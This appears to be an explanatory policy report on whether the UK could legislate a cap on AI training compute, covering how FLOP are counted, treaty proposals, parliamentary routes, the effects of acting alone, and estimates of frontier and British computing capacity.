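# Mandatory limits on AI training compute in the UK: why they are thought unlikely and what could bring them about

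## What a training-compute cap is and how the UK could make one

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or to build new models in general. Supporters want governments to be able to slow or stop the development of the most powerful systems. They focus on computation because it depends on many expensive, specialised chips, which a state can find and count. The United Kingdom has no such cap, and its government has shown no wish to introduce one. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected even a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

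### Counting training compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts them as it works through a body of data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations the computer performs in this process. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The statistics website Our World in Data equates one FLOP with one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division.

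Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the speed that chip makers advertise. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

For a large language model there is a simple approximation, which the European Commission (2025) includes in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*:

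C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from the two passes the computer makes for each token. The forward pass, which produces a prediction, takes roughly two operations per parameter, a figure that Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives for many common types of network layer. The backward pass, which finds how each parameter should change, takes about four more.

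Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13) takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or nine trillion trillion operations. The formula assumes that every parameter is used to process every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those P should include only the active ones.

An inspector who knows nothing about the model's design can instead calculate the total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. If each chip has a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second and achieves half of it, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, the 9 × 10^24 model would need about five million chip-hours,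 or 10,000 H100s for three weeks.

Deciding which computation to count is harder than adding it up. The European Commission counts fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model) and the computation a developer uses to generate private artificial training data, even data it later discards. It leaves out safety tests, exploratory research, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one (distillation). Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to its compute. They wrote in 2024, before developers began to use large amounts of compute for the reinforcement learning that follows that run.

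Under a cap, these choices would determine whether a developer had broken the law, whereas under a reporting rule they are mostly bookkeeping. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer could report 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below a legal limit of 10^25, for a run that used 1.17 × 10^25. The treatment of distillation would matter especially in Britain. If a UK cap copied the EU's exclusion, a company could train a huge parent model abroad and then lawfully distil it in the UK.

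### Caps and thresholds

Legislators already write FLOP figures into law, but as thresholds rather than caps. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which extra duties apply. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP and presumes that a model above it poses "systemic risk". The developer may still train the model, but must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, but *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on the limits of such rules, lists that order as revoked.

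A cap forbids the training itself, at least without permission. The clearest proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit every training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The draft calls the upper figure the "Strict Threshold", although it works as a cap.

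At 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the model in the worked example is just below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so its developer would not have the extra duties. Under the draft treaty, the same model would be illegal because its training compute would be nine times the limit.

An argument for thresholds is therefore not necessarily an argument for caps. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as a first filter because it is easy to measure, developers can estimate it before training starts, and it tends to rise with a model's abilities. They also call it a crude proxy for those abilities and an even cruder one for risk, and conclude that compute alone should generally not determine what safety measures a developer must take. If a harmless model exceeds the limit, a cap would stop anyone from having it, while a filter would only require its developer to do some tests and paperwork. Heim and Koessler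 do accept precautionary measures that depend on compute, provided regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary. A cap with a permit system would be fairly close to such a measure.

### What a UK law could limit

The most familiar design is a ceiling on the compute used in each training run. It is easy to state, and a developer can tell in advance whether a planned run complies. But it does not limit the number of runs, and developers can build a stronger model without exceeding it. *Beyond Training* lists four ways to do so, which Pistillo and Villalobos had identified in earlier work: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding an already trained model, and using more compute when the model answers questions.

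Parliament could instead limit a developer's research compute, meaning all the computing power it uses to create new models. That would cover the failed experiments and exploratory work that the EU's method leaves out. California's SB 27, a bill of December 2026, takes this approach by capping the share of computing power that the largest developers may devote to frontier research (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*, a post supporting the bill). Such a limit requires a regulator to inspect a company's accounts and job schedules. If the limit is set as a share, a developer that doubles its stock of chips also doubles its allowance.

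A government could also limit the chips themselves. Scher and colleagues would require any concentration of computing power greater than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be at a monitored site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements, of which two included caps on chip production and seven included a register of chip locations. Britain could do little about production, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips. But Britain could license the data centres that house them, or refuse permission for more.

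Chips are easier to find than training runs, but only when many are in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect only sites above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site with about 1,000 H100s could still complete the 9 × 10^24 run in about seven months. The greater drawback of limiting chips is that the same chips also run finished models for hospitals, banks and other users. A limit would therefore restrict the use of AI as well as its development, unless inspectors could tell the two apart.

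The limit would need revising whichever quantity the law used. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less training compute, which is a reason to lower a limit over time. Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise one, for instance if models of a given size turn out to be safe. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would leave such decisions to an international agency whose limits would have legal force in every signatory country. A British cap would need someone in the UK with the legal power to change it.

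### Whose training it would cover

A cap on training within the UK would be the simplest to enforce, because the machines, staff and electricity supply would be within reach of British inspectors. But a developer could avoid it by renting computers in another country. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that firms based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

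Parliament could go further and cover training that people or companies in Britain direct, wherever the chips are. The cap would then apply to a London laboratory that sent a job to a data centre in Texas. Deciding who directs a training run would be difficult, because research teams for large models often work across several countries, and a company could move formal responsibility for a project to a foreign office while the same people carried on with the work.

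The widest version would apply to models on sale in the UK. It would be a market-access condition, a rule that a product must meet before customers in a country can buy or use it. This would put pressure on foreign developers but would not stop them from training anything. The only sanction would be losing British customers, and those customers would lose access to the model. Business Quarter reported that Reynolds made a similar objection to compulsory testing, warning that British rules might restrict access to overseas technology. UK law can apply to foreign suppliers in principle. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers regulate certain AI services provided from abroad if they have links with the UK.

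### How such a law would pass

A cap would have little existing law to build on. The UK has no statute on frontier AI, the most capable models of their time. Existing regulators apply their own rules to AI in their sectors, according to *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom*, a guide by the law firm CMS. The government's AI expertise is in the AI Security Institute (AISI), which it founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute to test new models before and after their release. AISI is not a regulator. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it cannot compel a company to hand over a model and depends on developers' goodwill.

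The usual way to make a new law is through a government bill, which must pass the House of Commons and the House of Lords and then receive royal assent, the monarch's formal approval. Ministers introduce almost all the bills that become law because the government controls most of Parliament's time, and a government with a Commons majority can usually get its bills through.

MPs who are not ministers can introduce private members' bills. One way is the Ten Minute Rule, which gives an MP ten minutes on a Tuesday or Wednesday to argue for a bill, in a full chamber and often with press attention. An opponent may reply for as long, and the House votes if anyone objects. The MP does not need a finished text at this point. Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019) describes these bills as essentially policy aims in legislative language, useful for starting a debate and testing the opinion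 of the House.

After that the bill joins a queue for one of 13 Fridays a year, about 65 hours in total. On the first seven, priority goes to bills from MPs who won places in a lottery. Speeches have no time limit, so one or two opponents can keep talking until the sitting ends at 2.30 pm. To force a vote, supporters need 100 MPs on a day when most are in their constituencies. If the House has not reached a bill by 2.30 pm, a single member's objection stops it from advancing. A compute cap would also require new public spending on inspectors, and a bill that involves such spending cannot get through its committee stage without a "money resolution", which only the government can propose.

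The Institute for Government's *Private members' bills* counts more than 2,500 such bills between 2010 and 2024, of which 110 became law. Only five of the 110 were Ten Minute Rule bills. The Hansard Society's figures show that five of 552 Ten Minute Rule bills passed between 2010 and 2019, less than 1%, which suggests that none passed in the following five years. A bill that fails can still lead to a change in the law. In 2018, one MP blocked a bill against "upskirting", taking photographs under people's clothing, but the government then took up the proposal and made it law.

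Supporters of a cap could also try to amend a bill already before Parliament. Backbenchers and peers may propose amendments, but these must fall within the bill's subject, and a government majority in the Commons can remove them. Ministers also add powers to bills in progress, as they did with the Crime and Policing Bill after concluding that online safety law did not cover every AI chatbot.

The last route is regulations, which a minister makes under authority from an existing Act, usually much faster than Parliament could pass a new one. Under the "affirmative" procedure, both Houses must approve regulations but cannot rewrite them. The 2026 Act, for example, allows regulations on illegal AI-generated content and on the use of AI services to commit certain serious offences. The House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) reported in October that ministers had not yet used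 this power. The power does not mention training compute, so a cap would almost certainly need a new Act to create the prohibition and a body to enforce it. The new Act could leave the FLOP figure to regulations so that a minister could change it as algorithms improved.

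## The case for a cap and the problem of acting alone

To win a new Act, supporters of a cap would have to persuade Parliament that compute is practical to control and that the danger justifies controlling it. Scher and colleagues write that many experts see around a 10% chance that future AI causes human extinction, and that developers are not on course to make a superintelligent system safe before someone builds one. A 10% risk justifies a measure that lowers it, but a British cap may not lower it if training only moves to another country.

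### Compute as a point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the argument for controlling compute its usual form. To build a model, developers need data, algorithms, compute and people who know how to combine them. Data and algorithms are files, so anyone who has them can copy them for almost nothing and send them across a border in seconds. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects that only one company can have at a time.

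Sastry and colleagues list four properties of compute. Large training runs are detectable, because they need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power. Access to chips is excludable, meaning a supplier or state can refuse it. Compute is also quantifiable. Finally, very few companies make the hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%. Aguirre, in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, adds that only one firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch them.

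The power supply is perhaps the hardest thing to hide. One H100 chip draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city. Scher and colleagues note that the transmission lines for such a site are visible even in public satellite images. A developer could bury the lines, but the digging would take a long time and would also be visible.

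Keeping chips from a determined buyer has proved harder. The same paper estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China despite American export controls. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at half its top speed could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a little over three weeks. A government enforcing a cap therefore has to control chip sales and also find large clusters of chips after they are sold.

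The chips themselves could do some of that work. Each one holds a secret cryptographic key with which it can sign messages. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that returns a signed message within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the station that sent the request. Aguirre describes other features that would let a chip connect only to approved chips, or stop it after a licensed amount of computation until someone renews the licence. By default, he says, the company that sells the chips would control these features. For Britain that would usually be an American company, so a British regulator would need foreign help to use them.

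Sastry and colleagues still do not recommend a cap. They discuss one possible version, a physical limit on the links between chips, to illustrate what a government could do, and say they differ widely among themselves on which such measures would be desirable. They also warn that better algorithms would weaken compute controls, that a small specialised model can be dangerous, and that controls give people a reason to evade them. They advise reserving compute controls for risks that justify intervention before any harm occurs.

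Later writers have mostly accepted the diagnosis but disagreed about the remedy. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) treats compute as an indicator of risk rather than something worth limiting for its own sake, and calls for a way to update any threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals since 2023, recommends a threshold above which developers would face rigorous oversight. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the American government regulate how companies divide up their compute, and adjust the rules as it measures what their models can do. The case for monitoring compute is now fairly strong, but arguing for a ceiling also requires a reason to think that oversight would not be enough. Supporters of a ceiling argue that it would not be, because nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent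 system safe.

### The proposed limits

The idea of a worldwide cap on AI compute dates back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft that borrowed principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. More recent proposals set the cap at very different levels. Scher and colleagues, Aguirre, and the campaign group ControlAI have all published figures, ControlAI's in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for British lawmakers. The times in the table assume that each H100 runs at half its top speed.

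| Proposal | Training compute | Time on 10,000 H100s | Above that figure | Who moves first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 2 days | Training is illegal | The US and China, together |
| ControlAI | 10^25 FLOP | 23 days | Training needs a licence | Individual countries |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 6 years | Training is illegal | The US |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP because they expect models of that size to be safe with current algorithms, and because it leaves some margin for better algorithms. The limit was already restrictive when they proposed it. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much compute.

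Their draft also sets a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the weights (the parameters) of many of them. A treaty cannot stop people from running those copies, but it could stop them from making large improvements. The draft sets the threshold for approval at 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s take around a week to reach. Hobbyists would not cross this threshold by accident, and models of this size have so far appeared harmless. The draft describes all its numbers as best guesses.

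Aguirre's proposed training cap of 10^27 FLOP was more than anyone had used for a model when he proposed it in March 2025, so it would have made no existing model illegal. He would also limit finished models to 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do, to stop an AI from operating too quickly for people to control. He admits that such high limits would probably not prevent AI powerful enough to cause serious disruption. He means them as a backstop against superintelligence and would deal with lesser dangers through licensing and strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if no one proves they were at fault.

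ControlAI gives no reason for its 10^25 FLOP threshold, which matches the figure in the EU's AI Act. Data centres with a capacity above 10^17 FLOP per second, about a hundred H100s, would need a separate licence. ControlAI also calls for an outright ban on AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, whatever its training compute. A new board could change the thresholds and order the shutdown of a model. The more often the regulator refused licences, the more the scheme would work as a cap.

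Scher and colleagues' limit is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's, mainly because they want to stop general progress near its 2025 level, while he wants to stop it shortly before superintelligence. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, so no measurement could settle which figure is right. A British minister who had to put a number in regulations would be judging how much risk is acceptable.

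The proposals also differ on the order of events. Scher and colleagues sketch a path in which the United States and China first exchange information, open secure lines of communication and tell each other about large training runs, and later accept a ban together. In Aguirre's example in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, the American government acts first. It asks every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips made there to stop any training run above the limit. It also presses other countries to follow, and may lift the pause if they refuse. Compulsory registration comes within about a year, followed by a treaty with China and the other countries that can make advanced chips.

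Only ControlAI asks any willing country to pass national laws. *A Narrow Path*, its full plan, begins with measures that countries should adopt immediately. International institutions come in a later phase, to keep rivalry between states from undoing those measures. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* applies this approach to Britain by proposing a domestic ban on superintelligence as "a first step toward an international agreement".

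### A London developer with American data centres

Suppose a company has its researchers in London and its large data centres in Texas. It plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100s about ten weeks. Suppose also that Parliament has made ControlAI's figure of 10^25 FLOP a fixed ceiling, with no licences above it, so the planned run is thirty times the limit.

If the cap covers only training within the UK, a company with staff in London that trains its models in Texas can carry on as before. Its staff can write the code in London, start the training run over the internet and monitor the results remotely. Inspectors would find no offence in British data centres, even if the company ran small experiments there, because each would be below the limit. The cap would give the company a reason not to build its largest training site in Britain, but it would not change where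 the company trains now.

A cap on training directed by people or companies in Britain would make the planned run illegal, unless the company moved formal responsibility for it abroad. An American subsidiary could take over the run while the London team continued to design the model, test ideas at small scale and share its conclusions with the subsidiary.

Parliament could close that route by covering anyone who makes a substantial contribution to a run above the limit. The company would then have to move its London researchers or take them off its most advanced models. Some would refuse to move, and the project might lose months while managers replaced them. This is the one case in which a British law would slow training in Texas. The delay would end once the company had rebuilt its team, and the law would not affect a competitor with no staff in Britain. The wider definition could also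 catch a university researcher who gives technical advice to an American laboratory.

The offence would be difficult to prove, because British inspectors have no right to enter a building in Texas. They would need the company's records and its employees' testimony. Scher and colleagues recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes for finding hidden computing sites. Those methods would be easier to use in this case than in most cross-border cases, because many of the witnesses live in London.

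The third possibility is a ban on selling models in the UK if they exceed the limit. Training such a model would be lawful, but the company would have to either cancel it or stay out of Britain. Suppose British customers provide 4% of its income. Cancelling the model would cost the company what customers in every other country would have paid for it, while staying out of Britain would cost it at most the 4%. It would stay out, and would do the same if the share were 2% or 10%.

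It might also offer British customers a distilled version below 10^25 FLOP, which would be lawful if Parliament had copied the EU's way of counting compute. Aguirre's method, in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, adds the parent model's compute, which would put the distilled version over the limit too. British businesses would then have to use older AI than their foreign competitors, and ministers say they fear losing access to foreign models.

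### What Britain would gain or lose by going first

Aguirre, who wants a cap, accepts much of the argument about relocation. He writes that companies can generally get around a local ban on a technology by moving, so he puts the ban on superintelligence among the matters that need international agreement. In Britain's case, most of the training may already take place abroad. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity. The London company had no large British training site to relocate. Britain could still lose its researchers and any training sites that companies would otherwise have built there later.

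How much rivals gain also depends on the size of the country that stops. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. A British pause would delay frontier development by less than six months unless the leading projects depended heavily on people or machines in the UK. If they do not, the cap would not affect the race between America and China, but London would lose work to American cities. The most important fact in the dispute is therefore how much frontier training takes place in Britain or under British direction.

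Supporters can correctly reply that a cap which affects few firms imposes little burden, but it also brings little benefit. The University of Surrey reported on a 2026 paper that called British-made frontier AI an "impossible task" and advised the UK to concentrate on running such models locally. If that is right, a ban on frontier training would forbid something that companies were not going to do in Britain anyway. Supporters who stress how few companies a cap would affect therefore weaken their own case for it, because a cap that stops no training does not prevent any dangerous models from being built.

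The reply works better as an argument about timing. It is politically easier to forbid a kind of data centre before anyone has paid for one and hired staff to run it. Scher and colleagues add that chips become harder to trace as they spread, which is another reason to begin early. But investors may see a cap on training as more than a minor restriction. A data centre that only runs finished models would be unaffected, but a company about to spend billions on chips may want to keep the option of training on them. Establishing whether the large projects planned for Britain depend on that option would require examining their contracts and planning documents.

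Britain's lack of leverage is harder to overcome. Aguirre's first step would cover any company that uses American-made chips or does business in America, and few developers could avoid both. The UK has no comparable control over the supply of chips, and its market is much smaller. The EU has several times as many consumers, yet Aguirre judges that its enforcement of the AI Act against American firms is weak, and that the Act does nothing to stop them from developing superintelligence outside Europe. Britain would have more leverage as part of a group of countries that closed their markets together, although the United States would still have most of the computers.

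The British campaign gives the most weight to the argument that Britain should set an example. Alex Sobel, the Member of Parliament who presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026, concedes in an article for PoliticsHome that the bill may not deliver an international agreement by itself. He argues that it would force the government to confront the threat, and he wants AI safety to be part of the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Britain could raise the subject as chair without a domestic law, but a law would give it a modest advantage in negotiations by protecting it from the charge of asking others for restraint it had not accepted itself.

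A British cap works as an example only if other countries follow it. It can help a government that doubts whether a cap is workable. But a government that holds back because it fears a rival will look at what that rival does, and neither Washington nor Beijing is racing against Britain. Companies seem to think in a similar way. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed that the heads of the AI laboratories "only want to do the non-unilateral things".

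In the arms treaties that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents, the leading powers accepted limits together. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the largest naval powers scrap ships at the same time, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Britain was one of the leading powers in 1922, but in the draft AI treaty the United States and China are the only initial members of the council that makes the decisions, and Britain would have no vote unless they agreed to add it.

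ControlAI proposes a different role for Britain depending on its audience. Its draft bill would have the UK lead the negotiations. Its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the American government, proposes that the United States regulate first and then persuade other countries, including the UK, to accept American standards. The two documents are compatible, since a campaign can reasonably ask every government to lead. But the British plan has little chance without the United States, while the American plan would work even if Britain had no cap.

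ControlAI points out that the UK led 28 governments in agreeing to intervene in AI development that poses severe risks, and obtained promises of restraint from leading companies. It did this without a cap of its own, so it evidently does not need one to influence others. But the companies' promises remained voluntary, and supporters of a cap can fairly argue that diplomacy without legislation has already been tried.

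The most convincing reply is that a national law would prepare the systems and expertise needed for a treaty. An international cap would need registers of chips, inspectors who understand training runs, and tested ways to tell training from the ordinary use of a model. Scher and colleagues say the steps governments could take now include tracking where AI chips are, sharing the locations of large data centres and paying for trial inspections. Britain could do all of this at home, and the results would be useful to other countries whether or not its example had persuaded them.

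However, a duty to register large groups of chips and report large training runs would create nearly all of that machinery without a ban, and at less risk to investment. A cap would add experience of refusing permission, such as deciding which projects deserve an exemption and defending a refusal in court. That experience is worth having only if companies apply to do large training runs in Britain.

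Parliament could avoid much of the disadvantage of acting alone by passing a cap that did not take effect at once. British Acts often let a minister decide when a section comes into force, and here the minister could wait until the United States and China had accepted equivalent limits. Companies would have no reason to leave before then, and Britain would have its law ready when they agreed. Such a law would set a weaker example, because Britain would be promising to stop only when the others did, but Scher and colleagues expect a halt to succeed only on that condition.

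## How much AI training a UK cap would catch

A UK cap can stop a dangerous model only if somebody trains it in Britain, or directs the training from there, and uses more compute than the cap allows. Developers rarely publish their training compute or say which data centres they used, and outside estimates for the leading models of late 2026 differ by a factor of ten or more. Britain's capacity for large training runs is easier to judge, because the country's best-known public AI machine is hundreds of times smaller than the largest American site.

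### Estimates for the leading models

Most public figures for training compute come from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models. If a developer has published enough detail, Epoch calculates the compute from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the chips used and the length of the training run. Its figure for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

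Epoch AI lacks those details for many models, so it works backwards from test scores. It takes models whose compute is known, fits a curve relating compute to the score on each test, and reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. To check the method, Epoch hid the true figure for each known model in turn and estimated it from the others. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Epoch does not use the method for "reasoning" models, which do extra computation before they answer, so it had no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

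By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that had probably used at least 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4, from 2023, was estimated at 2.1 × 10^25 and Grok-3, from February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26. The largest run in Epoch's summary is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. Some of the entries are little more than guesses. The figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, is labelled "Speculative", which Epoch's *Data on AI Models* defines as accurate to within a factor of 30 in either direction. Taken literally, the true figure could be anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 4.5 × 10^27, a range that includes three of the four round numbers a legislator might choose as a cap.

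The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If that growth had continued after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest training run of December 2026 would use around 5 × 10^27 FLOP. But OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes this to the company's decision to focus on the later stages of training with a smaller model.

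### Two figures from late 2026

On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, criticised a proposal to regulate models above 10^25 FLOP. He put the leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times higher (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Four days later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10^26, some considerably less. He thought outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude takes to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

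Both men could be right, because Sacks was describing the top of the whole industry and McCandlish was describing most of one company's releases, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", as he wrote on X. A company that released five models below 10^26 and one at 10^27 could truthfully say the same as McCandlish. EconoTimes doesn't list the models or give the counting method behind Sacks's figure. McCandlish's count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong.

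In that discussion another user, Vladimir Nesov, argued that the statement allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov had earlier guessed 1.3 × 10^27 for Mythos 5 by working out how large a model the available chips could train and serve. After McCandlish's post, Nesov instead reasoned from a figure of 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0. One sentence from someone with access to the records moved a careful outside estimate by about a factor of four, which suggests that the other outside estimates are not firm either.

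McCandlish's figure is the better evidence, at least for Claude, because he has seen the numbers, while Sacks gives a round figure without stating a source. Anthropic gains something from looking more efficient than its rivals, but McCandlish used the figure to support a lower regulatory threshold of 10^25, which he expects would affect Anthropic more than most developers. Most likely, a handful of models are above 10^26, with perhaps one or two near 10^27, and many very capable models are below 10^26.

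In a study covering OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI found that final training runs use only a minority of the companies' research and development compute. A cap on single runs would not limit the rest.

### Computing capacity in Britain

The UK's best-known public AI machine is Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol opened to researchers in 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. Cambridge has a smaller machine, Dawn. The largest known AI data centre in the world is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. Epoch AI estimates that it can do as much computation as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Since a GH200 has about the same top speed as an H100, Colossus 2 has roughly 275 times the computing capacity of Isambard-AI.

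Private capacity in Britain is harder to count. The UK has no register of AI chips, and cloud companies seldom say how many they keep in each country. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but some of their chips are in Europe. The estimated 75% share located in the US leaves a quarter for Britain, China and all other countries combined.

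A private site would need about 33,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and about 325,000 to reach 10^27. Companies have announced British sites on the smaller of these scales, but they are still planned and can't yet train models.

There is no public evidence that anyone has carried out a frontier-scale training run in the UK, though developers disclose so little that one could have gone unreported. What is known about the hardware is consistent with there having been none. xAI (now SpaceXAI) trained Grok-3 at its Memphis site, and Anthropic's partner Amazon built one of the largest American sites, with the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, in New Carlisle, Indiana.

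Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists its Gemini 3 Pro model under the United Kingdom. That listing records where the developer is based, not where the chips are. A cap on training directed from Britain might therefore catch Gemini, one of the world's most important model families, even though a cap on training inside Britain would probably have caught no frontier model so far.

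### What Isambard-AI could train

No training run keeps every chip fully busy, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. If Isambard-AI achieved 40% of its top speed in the 16-bit number format that developers commonly use for training, its output over 90 days would be:

5,448 chips × 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

That is slightly less than GPT-4 took, and it assumes that the university turns away every other user for three months. The 40% is also on the high side. Epoch AI uses a range of 15% to 35% for the main stage of training, which would lower the total to between 0.6 and 1.5 × 10^25. Training with 8-bit numbers would raise it again, because these chips can process them about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A law that counted operations without specifying the number format would treat the 8-bit and 16-bit versions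 of a run alike, although the 8-bit version takes around half the machine time.

At the 40% rate, Isambard-AI would take about 15 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and at Epoch's rates between 17 and 39 years. Nobody would attempt a run that long, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. For similar economic reasons, Epoch AI judges runs of more than about nine months to be a poor use of resources. Nine months on the whole of Isambard-AI would yield about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Colossus 2, at the same 40% rate, could do that in about a day and reach 10^27 FLOP in 20 days.

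The table sets these figures against four possible caps. All the times assume 40% use.

| Cap | Models above it by mid-2025 | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Time on all of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 50 to 100 | 325 | 5 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 | 3,250 | 8 weeks |
| 10^26 FLOP | Grok-3 and perhaps Claude Opus 4 | 33,000 | 18 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | None known | 325,000 | 15 years |

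A cap of 10^26 or 10^27 that applied only to training within the UK would not prohibit any training run that the public machines could practically do. On those machines, a cap of 10^25 would affect only a project that had most of Isambard-AI to itself for two months. At 10^24, the figure in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, those in Britain most likely to exceed the cap would be university researchers and small companies, whose models would be far behind the frontier. Parliament could exempt them, but a purely domestic cap would then restrain almost no one until larger private sites opened.

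### How a fixed cap dates

The faster training methods improve, the faster a fixed cap would loosen. If methods improved threefold a year, a developer would need a third as much compute each year to match a given capability. After two years, 10^26 FLOP would achieve what had taken 9 × 10^26 at the start, so an unchanged cap would in effect be nine times looser.

Until recently, the usual estimate was that algorithmic progress made AI models three times more efficient each year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, derived this figure from the falling price of running open models (those whose weights anyone can download) at a fixed level of performance, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares it with an Epoch finding that the compute needed for a fixed performance halves every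 eight months, and with a guess of fourfold a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The three figures are similar, but this is weak support for applying them to a training cap, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running models, whereas a cap's reach depends on the compute needed to train them.

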